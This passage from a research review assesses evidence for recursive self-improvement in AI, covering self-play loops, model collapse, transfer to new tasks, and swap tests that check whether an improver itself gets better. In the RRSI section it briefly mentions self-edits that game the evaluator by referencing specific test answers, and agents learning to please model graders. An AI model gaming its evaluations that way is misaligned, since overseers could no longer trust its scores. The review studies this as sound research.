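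When they removed the novelty check, the score declined only mildly in later rounds and stayed above the base model's. When they removed the validity check, it collapsed. So the loop depended on the validity check, which came from outside it. Even so, the solver is a crude judge of validity. Based on their figures for 297 held-out questions, it rejected 86% of the invalid ones in round 10 but also about 40% of the valid ones. Its most common answer was correct for only about 55% of the valid questions in the round 10 sample.

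Self-play for open-ended writing has even less to check its outputs against, because there is no correct answer to vote on. *G-Zero* (2026) proves that such a loop can get close to the best possible policy if quality is a linear function of known features. The guarantee weakens as the loop's own labeling errors accumulate.

### Model collapse

A loop can also decay without any proposer when a model trains on its own text, which researchers call model collapse. *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced repetitive sequences after extended training on its own output. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues found that simply retraining the more modern OLMo-2 models on their own text for several rounds improved neither their prediction of text nor their performance on other tasks, whatever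 the size of the model.

A toy example shows why this happens and when it does not. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people, fits a bell curve to them, and throws the measurements away. They then draw 100 artificial heights from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. If heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the first estimate of the average is typically off by 1 cm. Each generation adds a new random error of about the same size, so after 100 generations the estimate is typically off by about 10 cm.

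The curve also gets narrower. With 100 samples, the standard way of fitting it underestimates the variance by 1% on average, and this shrinkage compounds with each generation. After 100 generations, the expected variance is about 37% of the original. This is the simplest form of the loss of diversity seen in R-Zero's questions.

Keeping the old data largely prevents the drift. If generation t fits its curve to all the heights so far, real and artificial, its new error counts for only 1/t of the average. The variance of the estimate after t generations is then

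(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of heights per generation. The sum never exceeds about 1.64, so the typical error stays below 1.3 cm forever. The estimate still never gets better than the first one, which used only real people.

To improve, a loop needs some way to tell good outputs from bad ones. In the arithmetic loop the checker does this, so its data can be better than the model's average output. Reports of collapse and reports of self-improvement can both be right, because the developers may be feeding back quite different selections of the model's text. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites work that found even a tiny share of synthetic data enough to cause collapse. The toy example suggests that this would depend heavily on the rest of the training data and on how developers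 filter it.

### Knowledge already in the weights

A pretrained model may have knowledge it doesn't use reliably, so a loop can improve for a while by training the model to use that knowledge more reliably. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, measured this in a single pass of training. They took long sums that a small model had solved in all eight attempts, ranked its correct solutions by how certain the model was of each word, and trained it to prefer the more certain ones. The model's success rate on the full set of sums rose from 10.6% to 29.3%.

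The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose much less, from 51.5% to 61.8%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from consistently solving problems that the model previously solved only occasionally. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the choice of ranking mattered more. With the same training method, rankings by the model's own judgement lowered its score from 67.8% to 55.4%.

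This kind of gain is real, and it shows that practice on solved problems can help with unsolved ones, which the arithmetic loop left unsettled. But a loop can use up the source of these gains. A loop that improves only in this way should plateau after a few rounds, as R-Quest did, although R-Quest's curve alone can't show that this was the reason.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train both a generator and a learner without any natural data. The generator searches for useful training sequences among the outputs of a universal Turing machine, a simple formal computer that can run any program. They then test the learner on natural data, and its prediction error falls predictably as self-play uses more compute. During training, the models also find recognisable mathematical sequences, much as AM found the primes. Cowsik and colleagues call this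 a proof of concept, and the learner's error can fall predictably while remaining far above that of an ordinary language model.

### Which runs meet the criterion

| Loop | Supplied at the start | Enters during the loop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go, search method, untrained network | Nothing new | Gains over 40 days |
| Absolute Zero design, as Pu and colleagues ran it | Pretrained model, Python interpreter | Interpreter's verdicts on programs | From 14% to 67–71%, then a ceiling |
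| R-Zero | Pretrained model | Nothing new | Up 2.9 points by round 3, then 11.6 below the start by round 10 |
| R-Quest | Pretrained model, GPT-5.6 Sol's labels | Repeats of those labels | Up 5.8 points by round 10, nearly all of it within five rounds |
| Self-play pretraining | Universal Turing machine, untrained models | Nothing new | Error on natural data falls predictably with compute |

AlphaGo Zero clearly meets the criterion, within one game. No language-model run does so yet. R-Quest comes closest in length. As a control, Li and colleagues tested the base model after it had learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels but before any self-play. It scored 47.1%, only 0.9 points above its original score, so the labels directly explain little of the gain. The other 4.9 points came from running the loop with the labels' help. But the evidence is a ten-round run on one small model. For their main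 comparison, Li and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its benchmark scores, so those benchmarks are not an independent test.

A loop that fails this criterion has not necessarily stalled for good. Liu and colleagues recommend that loops themselves search for outside documents that bear on the solver's mistakes. They warn that adding a fixed collection of documents is not enough, because the loop will eventually exhaust it too and stall again. A loop that searched well could keep improving for a long time, as people do. For such a loop, the account of inputs should record who decided what to look for.

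The self-play pretraining design is the best starting point for a stricter test, because its developers can rule out human text as the source of its gains. They could fix everything the loop receives at the start, name in advance the compute level at which they expect its progress to flatten, and audit it on natural data after training it well beyond that level. A similar test of a language model that starts from pretrained weights would need a second arm in which the same model gets the same outside inputs and compute, but no repeated rounds.

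## Transfer to tasks outside the training domain

According to Lenat, AM slowed down because its heuristics suited sets but not numbers. A learned loop can work out its own methods, but those methods may suit only the tasks it practised on. If so, its task set limits it much as the heuristics limited AM, and someone has to write and score new tasks before it can improve at anything else. To rule this out, researchers have to test the loop on tasks from outside its training domain.

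### What can transfer, and how far

Three different things can carry over to new tasks:

- The solver's skill, when training changes the model itself. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a model that got better at fixing software after training on office tasks. This was one model and one training run, with no comparison against the same amount of training on software.
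- An artefact that the loop produced, such as a prompt or agent code (the tools, memory and control logic around a fixed model). In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), moving written skill files between two language models raised the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, by about 4 points on average.
- The ability to improve, when an improver that developed in one field makes faster progress in another.

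The new tasks may come from the same benchmark as the training tasks, from another benchmark in the same field, or from a different field. Researchers can also keep the tasks and replace the underlying model to test whether the loop has only adapted to the original model.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, measured several of these distances with six games, played mostly through text. They tested three methods that rewrite an agent's notes, prompts or code. Each method practised on each game, giving 18 cases.

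| Tested on | Cases with a gain |
|---|---|
| Tasks the agent had met earlier in the run | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks in the same game, equally difficult | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| Another game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| A game that needs a different main ability | 5 of 8 (one method only) |

Gains on new tasks became less common the further the tasks were from the training domain, except perhaps in the last row, which covers fewer cases. All three methods did better at Sweepmine after practising on Hero, but slightly worse at Hero after practising on Sweepmine. Two of the games have only five fixed evaluation tasks each, so some of these gains and losses are probably noise.

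### What a sound test needs

Researchers should seal the test tasks before the run starts, which is stricter than withholding feedback from those tasks. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), a robot loop succeeded in ten out of ten attempts at one task by round 4, although that task had never generated feedback of its own. But the loop used such tasks to check that new changes did no harm, so changes that hurt performance on them were less likely to survive. The paper therefore claims only transfer without direct feedback.

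The baseline should be the system before self-improvement, given the same budget. Otherwise, a high score on a new benchmark may only show that the underlying model was already good at it.

Finally, the gain should not come from a general repair, such as a fix to the output format. Suppose an agent gets 40 out of 100 tasks right in a new field, and on another 15 it finds the right answer but writes it in a form the grader can't parse. A loop that learned to fix the format on its training tasks would raise the score to 55 without learning anything about the new field. The repair is useful, but it can happen only once, so it is weak evidence that the loop will keep improving. Researchers can check for this by repairing the baseline's format by hand before comparing scores, or by looking at how the baseline failed on each newly solved task.

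Another sign of a general repair is a gain that appears regardless of which tasks the loop practised on. In *RecurSciBench* (2026), agents evolved on one of four sciences and then took the same 20 test tasks from all four. Two systems improved on physics whichever science they had evolved on. One of them, after evolving on chemistry, gained 0.2% on chemistry and 7.3% on physics. The paper attributes such gains to general rules that happen to suit tasks in another science. With so few test tasks, noise could also explain some of the pattern.

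### RRSI

In *RRSI* (regularized recursive self-improvement), Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a loop that edits the agent code around a fixed model, Claude Opus 4.8. In each round, the agent attempted 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark, the same model proposed edits, and the loop scored the edits on those tasks. They added regularizers, which are restrictions that keep a learning system from fitting the quirks of its data, in two places.

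Some of them restrict the proposals. The number of edits that can be combined in one proposal shrinks during the run. For example, with a maximum of five and a minimum of one, the formula allows five edits at the start, three halfway through and one at the end. The improver also receives a record of every earlier attempt so that it doesn't retry failed ideas.

The others restrict what the loop accepts. A critic rejects edits that mention specific tasks or answers before they can earn an inflated score. A new version may not score below the best so far by more than the measured noise, and it has to score higher if it uses more tokens. The loop also lists parts of the code that no longer help as candidates for deletion.

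They then removed the restrictions and ran the loop again. The "other benchmarks" are JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents, three collections of professional tasks that the loop never used.

| Version | 120 evolution tasks | 40 unseen legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevolved agent | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| No regularizers | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
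| Acceptance rules only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Proposal rules only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The loop without regularizers reached the highest score of the five on its own tasks, 92.8, but gained only 0.6 points elsewhere. Full RRSI gained 1.1 points on its own tasks and 3.9 elsewhere. The two loops scored almost the same on the 40 unseen legal tasks, so researchers who tested only on held-out tasks from the same benchmark would have judged them equally good.

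Four earlier methods had the same problem. Each started from the same agent and improved on the legal tasks, but none gained more than about a point on the other benchmarks. Two finished below the starting agent, the worse by 1.7 points.

RRSI's final agent uses 55% more tokens than the unevolved one, which weakens the evidence from its transfer gain. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain from evolution comes from extra computing. Comparing the two agents at the same computing budget would show how much.

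A model grades the legal tasks and at least two of the other benchmarks, so the agent might have learned to write in a way that such graders score highly. Xia and colleagues addressed this possibility well by repeating the experiment in engineering design, where simulators do the grading. The evolved agent gained 4.9 points on its own benchmark and 4.3 on another.

The test with a new model is less convincing. Agent code that evolved with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised that model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 64.6% to 78.7%. The same code raised the score of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 11.2% to 14.6%, or about three tasks. The loop had also evolved the code on these same tasks, so only the model was new.

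### The Mendel Gödel Machine

Coding agents that rewrite their own code usually base each change on the record of one failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt with another agent's on the same task. Comparing across tasks could help with transfer, since a weakness that shows up in two tasks is less likely to be specific to either.

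In one experiment, the loop ran with a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on a 60-task subset of the programming benchmark Polyglot, and the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The agent was then frozen and tested on two benchmarks that involve fixing whole software repositories.

| Benchmark | Initial agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot (evolution tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
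| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier method that uses only single failures, gained 27 points on Polyglot with the same number of evaluations and edits, but almost none of that improvement carried over to tasks outside the training domain.

The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42.4 points on Polyglot, but only 10.0 on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Because the starting scores differ, it is fairer to compare how much of the distance to 100% the loop closed, which was 86% on Polyglot, 12% on SWE-bench Pro and 23% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

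There is moderate evidence of transfer, all of it from coding tests. The scores are consistent with subsets of 60 tasks, which would make the gains six and eight tasks. If we treat the scores before and after as independent samples, each gain is at most about 1.5 standard errors, and the combined gain is about 2. Liu and colleagues also say that cost limited the number of independent runs, so the difference between the two methods may partly reflect one good run.

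The reported gains are larger when the model changes, but a general repair is a likely explanation. Agent code that evolved on SWE-bench Verified, another repository benchmark, raised Qwen's score there from 68.3% to 78.3%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, the same code raised the score from 45.0% to 75.0%. The stronger model started 23 points behind, which would be odd unless the original code suited it badly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's code also gained 25 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so much of the gain probably came from fixing a problem that held that model back.

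### Hyperagents

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ability to improve can transfer. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which solves tasks, with a meta agent, which makes improvements. The meta agent can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. This extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-rewriting coding agent that had a fixed procedure for deciding what to change.

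The starting program is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model, and its meta agent receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. In each iteration, the loop picks a program from an archive, has it write a modified copy of itself, scores the copy and adds it to the archive.

The loop favours programs that score well and have few descendants. Each program gets the weight

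w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is its score, m is the average of the three best scores so far, and n is the number of working copies it has produced. If m is 0.6, a program that scores 0.6 and has no copies gets a weight of 0.5. A program that scores 0.7 but already has three copies gets 0.18, so the loop is more likely to pick the first. The program can't edit this rule, the tasks or the evaluator.

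Zhang and colleagues ran the loop five times, for 100 iterations each, on two kinds of task at once. The tasks were predicting whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper and writing reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. On unseen papers, median accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a reviewing program written by people. For the robot, the practice task was walking and the test was raising its body as high as possible, where the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

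They then moved to a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems, where the agent has to give the same mark as a human expert. From each of the five runs they took one program, chosen for how much its descendants had improved rather than for its own score. They froze its improver and gave it 50 iterations to produce better graders. Their measure, improvement@50, is the test score of the best grader, chosen on separate validation tasks, minus that of the starting grader.

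The transferred programs all began with a median score of 0%, and after 50 iterations their best graders had a median of 63%. The original improver, given the same 50 iterations, had a median of 0%, as did improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had customised for the two earlier fields.

One objection is that the task agent was transferred along with the improver, so the better graders may have developed from code for reviewing papers. In a revision dated 3 November 2026, Zhang and colleagues address this by taking the series of code changes behind each transferred program and removing the changes to either the task agent or the improver.

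| Transferred part | Improvement@50 in each of five runs (points) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Improver only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

In every run, the improver alone does about as well as both parts together, so the objection mostly fails. Comparing the first and third rows is effectively a swap test, since an earlier and a later improver work on the same starting system. The transferred improvers had built tools for tracking scores across versions and a memory of earlier lessons. In one entry, an improver noted that one version was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and suggested combining its reasoning with the better balance of another.

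The starting score of 0% is a bigger problem, because the initial grader failed only for putting its output in the wrong format and might otherwise have graded quite well. There are only four possible marks, so random guessing in the right format would score about 25%. Part of the 63-point gain therefore comes from fixing the format, and a fairer baseline would be the initial grader with only that fixed. Still, the original improver mostly failed to make even that fix in 50 iterations, so the transferred improvers had learned something it lacked.

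The advantage of transfer also looks smaller in longer runs. When the loop ran for 200 iterations and the improver could keep changing, transferred programs reached 64% and programs that started from scratch reached 61%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that improvements may accumulate from one run to the next. But we would expect the same result if the transferred improver had a head start and the other one caught up.

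One experiment avoids the formatting problem because it starts from a good human-written grader. With a transferred improver, the grader's score on the 100 test tasks rose from 67% to 70%. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used for development, it rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. A matching run with the original improver would show how much of the improvement came from transfer.

### Other tests of Hyperagents

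In *RecurSciBench*, Hyperagents gained 5.1% on physics after evolving on physics, but lost between 0.9% and 8.7% after evolving on each of the other sciences. This doesn't contradict the maths-grading result, because the benchmark tests the evolved agent without further iterations, while Zhang and colleagues gave theirs 50 more. Before those iterations, their transferred programs also scored about zero in the new field.

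The results from Xu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the idea that a learned way of improving transfers to new fields. They tested their agents without further practice, and Hyperagents improved in five of eight transfers between games that need different abilities. But when they used a language model to classify the changes that survived to the end of each run, they found that none had altered the improver, even though Hyperagents was allowed to edit it. All the gains came from changes to the task agent. The language model may have missed a few cases, but if the improver never changes, there is no better way of improving to transfer to a new field. Whether Hyperagents develops one may depend on the tasks and the starting code.

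### Do human experts transfer any better?

This criterion is arguably too strict, because a person can keep improving at chess for years without becoming a better surgeon.

Research on human skill supports a version of this objection. According to *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), practice carries over when the tasks make similar demands and the learned rules respond to general cues, such as noticing that attention has drifted. Rules tied to surface details, such as a particular sound, don't carry over in the same way. So people can transfer some skills to very different tasks, but there is no reason to expect this of every skill.

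A loop that fails to transfer may still have escaped the plateau within its own domain. AlphaGo Zero learned only Go, and it is still the clearest example of a closed loop that kept improving.

But many of the failures were between tasks much more alike than chess and surgery. The unregularized version of RRSI gained almost nothing when it moved from one set of professional tasks to others, with the same underlying model. Some loops also made their agents worse at the new tasks, which learning an unrelated skill doesn't usually do to people. In *GDPevo* (2026), agents learned skills from examples in one area of business software and then applied them in another. Five of the six transfers lowered the score, by up to 5 points.

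People also bring their ability to learn when they change fields. A chess player who goes to medical school already knows how to study. Hyperagents tests something closer to this ability than to the evolved agent's direct performance in a new field. How much experience a system needs in the new field is a separate question.

How far the test tasks should be from the training domain depends on the claim. A developer who claims a better coding agent needs to show gains on coding benchmarks that the loop never used. A developer who claims general self-improvement needs to show gains in other fields, and Chen and colleagues say that this claim has a scope gap if the evidence comes only from benchmarks that a computer can check.

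A developer could also run the loop afresh in each field instead of relying on transfer. This may be affordable, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that 100 iterations on paper review and robot rewards used about 84 million tokens. But each field also needs tasks with trustworthy scores. For maths grading, the loop used 200 solutions that human experts had already marked, so the number of fields it could cover would depend on how many such collections people were willing to make.

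## Whether the improvement procedure itself gets better

A self-improvement loop run afresh in each field would achieve far more if its improver also got better along the way. Lenat wanted something like this when he let EURISKO's heuristics rewrite one another. Improvement in the improver is what would make the loop recursive, and a rising score can't establish it, because scores can also rise when the improver never changes.

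Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used a system called AIDE² to improve a research agent, a program that directs a language model to write, test and revise code. An outer agent rewrites the code of this inner agent. The rewritten agent works on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget, and AIDE² keeps the rewrite if the results on hidden data beat the best so far. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² kept seven, which raised the inner agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778.

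An agent that engineers at the company Weco had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The final inner agent also matched or beat it on four benchmarks not used in the run, so the gains were probably real. But Weco's agent was also the outer agent, which made the improvements, and it stayed the same throughout.

### The diagonal problem

When the improver changes, the solver changes too. In round 1 the first improver works on the first solver, and in round 10 the tenth works on the tenth. The run doesn't show what the tenth improver would have done with the first solver. In a grid with solvers along the top and improvers down the side, a run fills in only the diagonal, so Chen and colleagues call this the diagonal problem.

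Their example has two solver states, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. State B might be a nearly finished program with one bug in its output format, for instance, while A is an empty file. Suppose the early improver works on A and the later one works on B:

| | From state A | From state B |
|---|---|---|
| Early improver | Gains 0.1 | Never tried |
| Later improver | Never tried | Gains 0.8 |

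Suppose an early improver raises solver A's score from 0 to 0.1, and a later improver raises solver B's score from 0 to 0.8. The later improver looks better by 0.7, but the two have the same skill if the early one would also have raised B's score to 0.8. If the early one would have raised it only to 0.1, the later improver is much better, yet the run would look the same. The solvers' starting scores can't distinguish these cases because both are zero.

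Let g(s, I) be the expected audited gain when improver I works on solver s with a given budget. The difference that the run shows has two parts:

g(B, later) − g(A, early) = [g(B, later) − g(B, early)] + [g(B, early) − g(A, early)]

The first bracket is the effect of the improver, which is 0 here, and the second is the effect of the solver's state, which is 0.7. The run measures only their sum.

Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the solver's state and history fully determine the improver, data from any number of runs will also fit an explanation in which the improver makes no difference. Rerunning the loop gives more precise measurements of the solver-improver pairings it already produces, but no data on other pairings. Random variation can help, because two runs may reach the same solver with different improvers, but researchers can't count on that.

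### The swap test

A swap test compares an earlier improver with a later one on the same starting system. Researchers give each improver a copy of that system and the same budget, then audit the resulting systems. They repeat this several times because an improver's proposals are partly random.

The copies must be identical except for the improver. Chen and colleagues did not count the original transfer test in Hyperagents because it moved the task agent together with the improver.

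Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, work out what this means for robots. They write one round of a loop as

x′ = U(φ, x, D) and φ′ = R(φ, x, D)

Here x is the solver, φ is the improver, and D is the experience available in that round. U produces the next solver and R produces the next improver. A swap test holds x fixed and varies φ. The robot's control policy and memory are part of x, so both copies start with the same policy and memory. The training code and the improver's own memory are part of φ, so the test swaps them along with the improver.

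Some components could belong to either the solver or the improver. For example, a model that predicts the results of the robot's actions is part of the solver when the robot plans with it, and part of the improver when it generates practice data.

Han and colleagues also distinguish two versions of the test. In one, both improvers learn from the same recorded experience, and in the other, each collects its own. An improver whose only advantage is choosing better grasps to practise will tie in the first version and win in the second.

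Which improver looks better can also depend on the starting system. Suppose the early improver gains 6 points from an early system and 2 from a late one, while the later improver gains 4 and 5. The later improver does better only on the late system, perhaps because it relies on tools that the early system doesn't have. Researchers who claim that the improver got better should therefore name the starting system, or the set of systems they averaged over.

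### Freezing the improver

A more common control is to run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. Zhang and colleagues used it for the Darwin Gödel Machine and again for Hyperagents.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a test on a coding benchmark, and it grows an archive of agents in the same way as Hyperagents.

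This is arguably recursive because editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. The frozen control tests whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. But the two arms soon have different solvers, so the result doesn't show that the last improver is better than the first.

Suppose that gains depend only on the improver. A loop with a frozen improver gains 5 points in each of four rounds, or 20 in total. A loop whose improver can change gains 5, 10, 6 and 4 points, or 25 in total. The second loop scores higher, although its last improver is worse than its first. A swap test between those two improvers would reveal the decline. Comparing totals can also hide a real improvement, if both loops reach the top of the benchmark before a better improver makes a difference to the score.

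The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later self-rewriting system, is based on the reported finding that an agent's own benchmark score can diverge from the scores of its descendants. This weakens the argument from coding skill, because an agent that codes well may not produce descendants that do.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the remedy, which is to judge an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent P solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two descendants solve 9 each, while agent Q solves 10 and its two descendants solve 13 each. P scores higher on its own, 60% against 50%, but its clade succeeds in 30 of 60 attempts and Q's in 36 of 60, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on Q. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which also gives clades with little evidence a chance.

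Its developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) accordingly describes it as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal. In practice, the system must estimate the value from a limited number of descendants. Descendants also inherit their parent's code, so a clade may succeed more because of a good starting point than because of good editing. The measure is a better guide to which agents to develop than an agent's own score, but does not replace a swap test.

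### STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early system whose developers did run a swap test. In STOP, an improver is a program that takes another program, a way of scoring it and a language model, and returns a better program. Since the improver is a program too, it can work on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The improver from round t − 1 takes its own code, the language model L and a score û, called the meta-utility, and returns the improver for round t. The meta-utility measures how much an improver raises the scores of solutions to ordinary tasks. The model's weights never change.

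Scoring improvers this way assumes that a program good at improving ordinary solutions will also be good at improving improvers, which resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's argument. It also assumes that choosing improvers for their gains in a single round will lead to larger gains over many rounds.

STOP tested the improver from each round on the same held-out tasks, starting from the same initial solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, the self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so the procedure's success depended on the model it used. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, so these failures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that the ability to edit an improver doesn't guarantee a better one.

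STOP also depended on a scoring method that people supplied. Meaningful improvements became rarer when its developers replaced the scoring function's code with an English description.

### MetaRSI

In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test on a more elaborate system. MetaRSI can write training examples from a model's own attempts, edit the prompts and tools around the model, or train its weights. A scheduler decides which to do next. After each term (one full run on a fixed budget), another agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions based on what worked. The model being improved, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays all of these roles.

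In the first term, the average score on four coding, science and maths benchmarks rose from 40.0 to 50.9. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the resulting system. On the same budget, the original improver raised one copy's score by 4.9 points, and the rewritten improver raised the other's by 7.2. Both figures are averages over five repetitions on sealed test tasks, and the rewritten improver did better on all four benchmarks.

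This test has the right design, and the later improver scored higher, but by a modest margin. The largest difference was 3.3 points on AIME, or at most two of the set's 60 problems. On Terminal-Bench, the difference was 1.6 points, or about one of 89 tasks.

The test also used a single starting system, and the agent that rewrote the scheduler had just studied that system's history. The new instructions may therefore suit this system better than others. Tan and colleagues also count the resources used to rewrite the improver in a separate budget, so the 2.3-point advantage doesn't show whether the rewrite was worth those resources.

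### AIDE²

Srikanth and colleagues argue that a loop can turn diminishing returns into accelerating ones only if the agents it discovers are better at running the loop than the agent that discovered them. They tested this by swapping the outer agent, which they call an ignition test. In one arm, the outer agent was AIDE47, the best agent from the first half of the eight-day run. In the other, it was still Weco's agent. Both arms started with AIDE47 as the inner agent, and each ran three times for 50 steps.

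The final scores averaged 0.780 with AIDE47 as the outer agent and 0.782 with Weco's. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say only that AIDE47 showed no obvious loss of ability in the new role. This is fair, because with three runs per arm the two averages would have to differ by about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant in an ordinary t-test.

Both averages are also close to 0.778, the original run's final score. The tasks may leave little room above that score, in which case even a much better improver could have raised the averages only slightly. The loop also used these scores to choose its own changes. Srikanth and colleagues say that more runs, with an outside audit of each final agent, would be too expensive.

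AIDE47 reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's agent. With only three runs each, this may be chance. If it isn't, AIDE47 would have won a test that stopped at step 20 but tied one that stopped at step 50. So giving both improvers the same budget isn't always enough, because the result can depend on how large that budget is.

Comparing improvers at many budgets avoids this problem. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines a system's grasp as the performance it can reach at each amount of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. One system's grasp dominates another's if it needs no more work to reach any performance level the other can reach. By this standard, AIDE47 would be a better improver only if it were ahead at some budgets and behind at none.

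### How often researchers run swap tests

In the census by Chen and colleagues, 26 of the 90 studies that call their own loop recursive self-improvement also claim a better improver. Most of them report some comparison that bears on this claim:

| Comparison | Studies | Favoured the new procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Same start, matched budget | 4 | 3 |
| Same start, budget not stated as matched | 3 | 3 |
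| Improver that can change against a frozen one | 7 | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as freezing the evaluator | 9 | 9 |
| None | 3 | – |

Only 4 of the 26 studies (15%) compared improvers from the same starting point with matched budgets. Treating the studies as a sample gives a 95% interval of 6% to 34%. Among eight well-known studies that claim a better improver, only STOP ran such a comparison.

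The four are STOP, MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS. STOP's result was mixed. Sivia's learned updater did better than its original updater when both were applied to the same skill. In MASS, a later version of the model was better at improving workflows, but the evidence depends on model judges, one of which had also written the tasks. Two benchmarks with executable tests showed no gain.

The near-unanimous results in the table are less impressive than they look, because the 26 studies are those whose researchers claim a better improver, and researchers who find no improvement are unlikely to claim one. AIDE², whose test was inconclusive, is not among the 26.

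The counts are also somewhat uncertain. Two independent codings agreed on the type of comparison for 81% of the studies. Half of the disagreements about whether a study had a matched comparison concerned only whether it stated equal budgets.

An improver and a solver that developed together may work well only as a pair, so a swap test could be too strict if it leaves the later system out of the starting points. Tan and colleagues included it. A loop can also be useful without passing a swap test, and a developer who claims only a better product can audit the product instead. The test matters when the claim is that the loop has become better at improving.

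### What compounding would require

Winning one swap test shows that one improver is better than another from a particular starting system. Compounding requires a series of wins with growing margins. Suppose two loops each produce four successive improvers, and every improver works on the same starting system with the same budget. The improvers gain 5, 7, 8 and 8.5 points in the first loop and 5, 6, 8 and 12 in the second. Each improver beats the one before it in both loops, but the margins shrink in the first (2, 1 and 0.5) and grow in the second (1, 2 and 4), so only the second compounds.

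Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement is easier to meet. A system has positive recursive gain when the successor it helps build can make a similar-sized improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources and information. These gains must continue through a series of systems, each of which helps build the next. Both loops in the example would meet the criterion if each improver had helped build its successor.

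Han and colleagues require even less. L3, the highest of their four levels of evidence, calls for a single swap test, in which a revised improver must beat a reference improver from the same starting points, with matched budgets and independent tests.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, add a condition about where the gains come from. What a system retains from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the improved improver must then help to produce its own next improvement. A robot that keeps missing a grasp meets the first requirement if it chooses a better repair because it remembers why earlier ones worked, and the second if it then uses that knowledge to change how it chooses repairs. Without such a condition, an engineer who installed a better improver every month could produce growing margins with no recursion.

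Luo and colleagues found robot studies that support improved behaviour, faster later learning and better learning procedures, but none that isolates a gain from recursion. They propose a two-round experiment that could isolate it. Fair comparisons are harder with physical robots because wear on parts such as grippers can't be reset the way software can. If the experimental conditions run one after the other, the second may start with a more worn robot.

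Sunehag points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each comparable improvement takes more work, for example because more machines are running in parallel. Faster progress at a company therefore wouldn't meet the criterion by itself.

None of the results so far shows compounding. MetaRSI comes closest, because Tan and colleagues extended both arms of their test to five terms:

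| | Gain in term 2 | Gain in term 5 | Total gain over five terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| With rewritten improver | 7.2 | 1.4 | 26.2 |
| Without | 4.9 | 0.7 | 20.7 |

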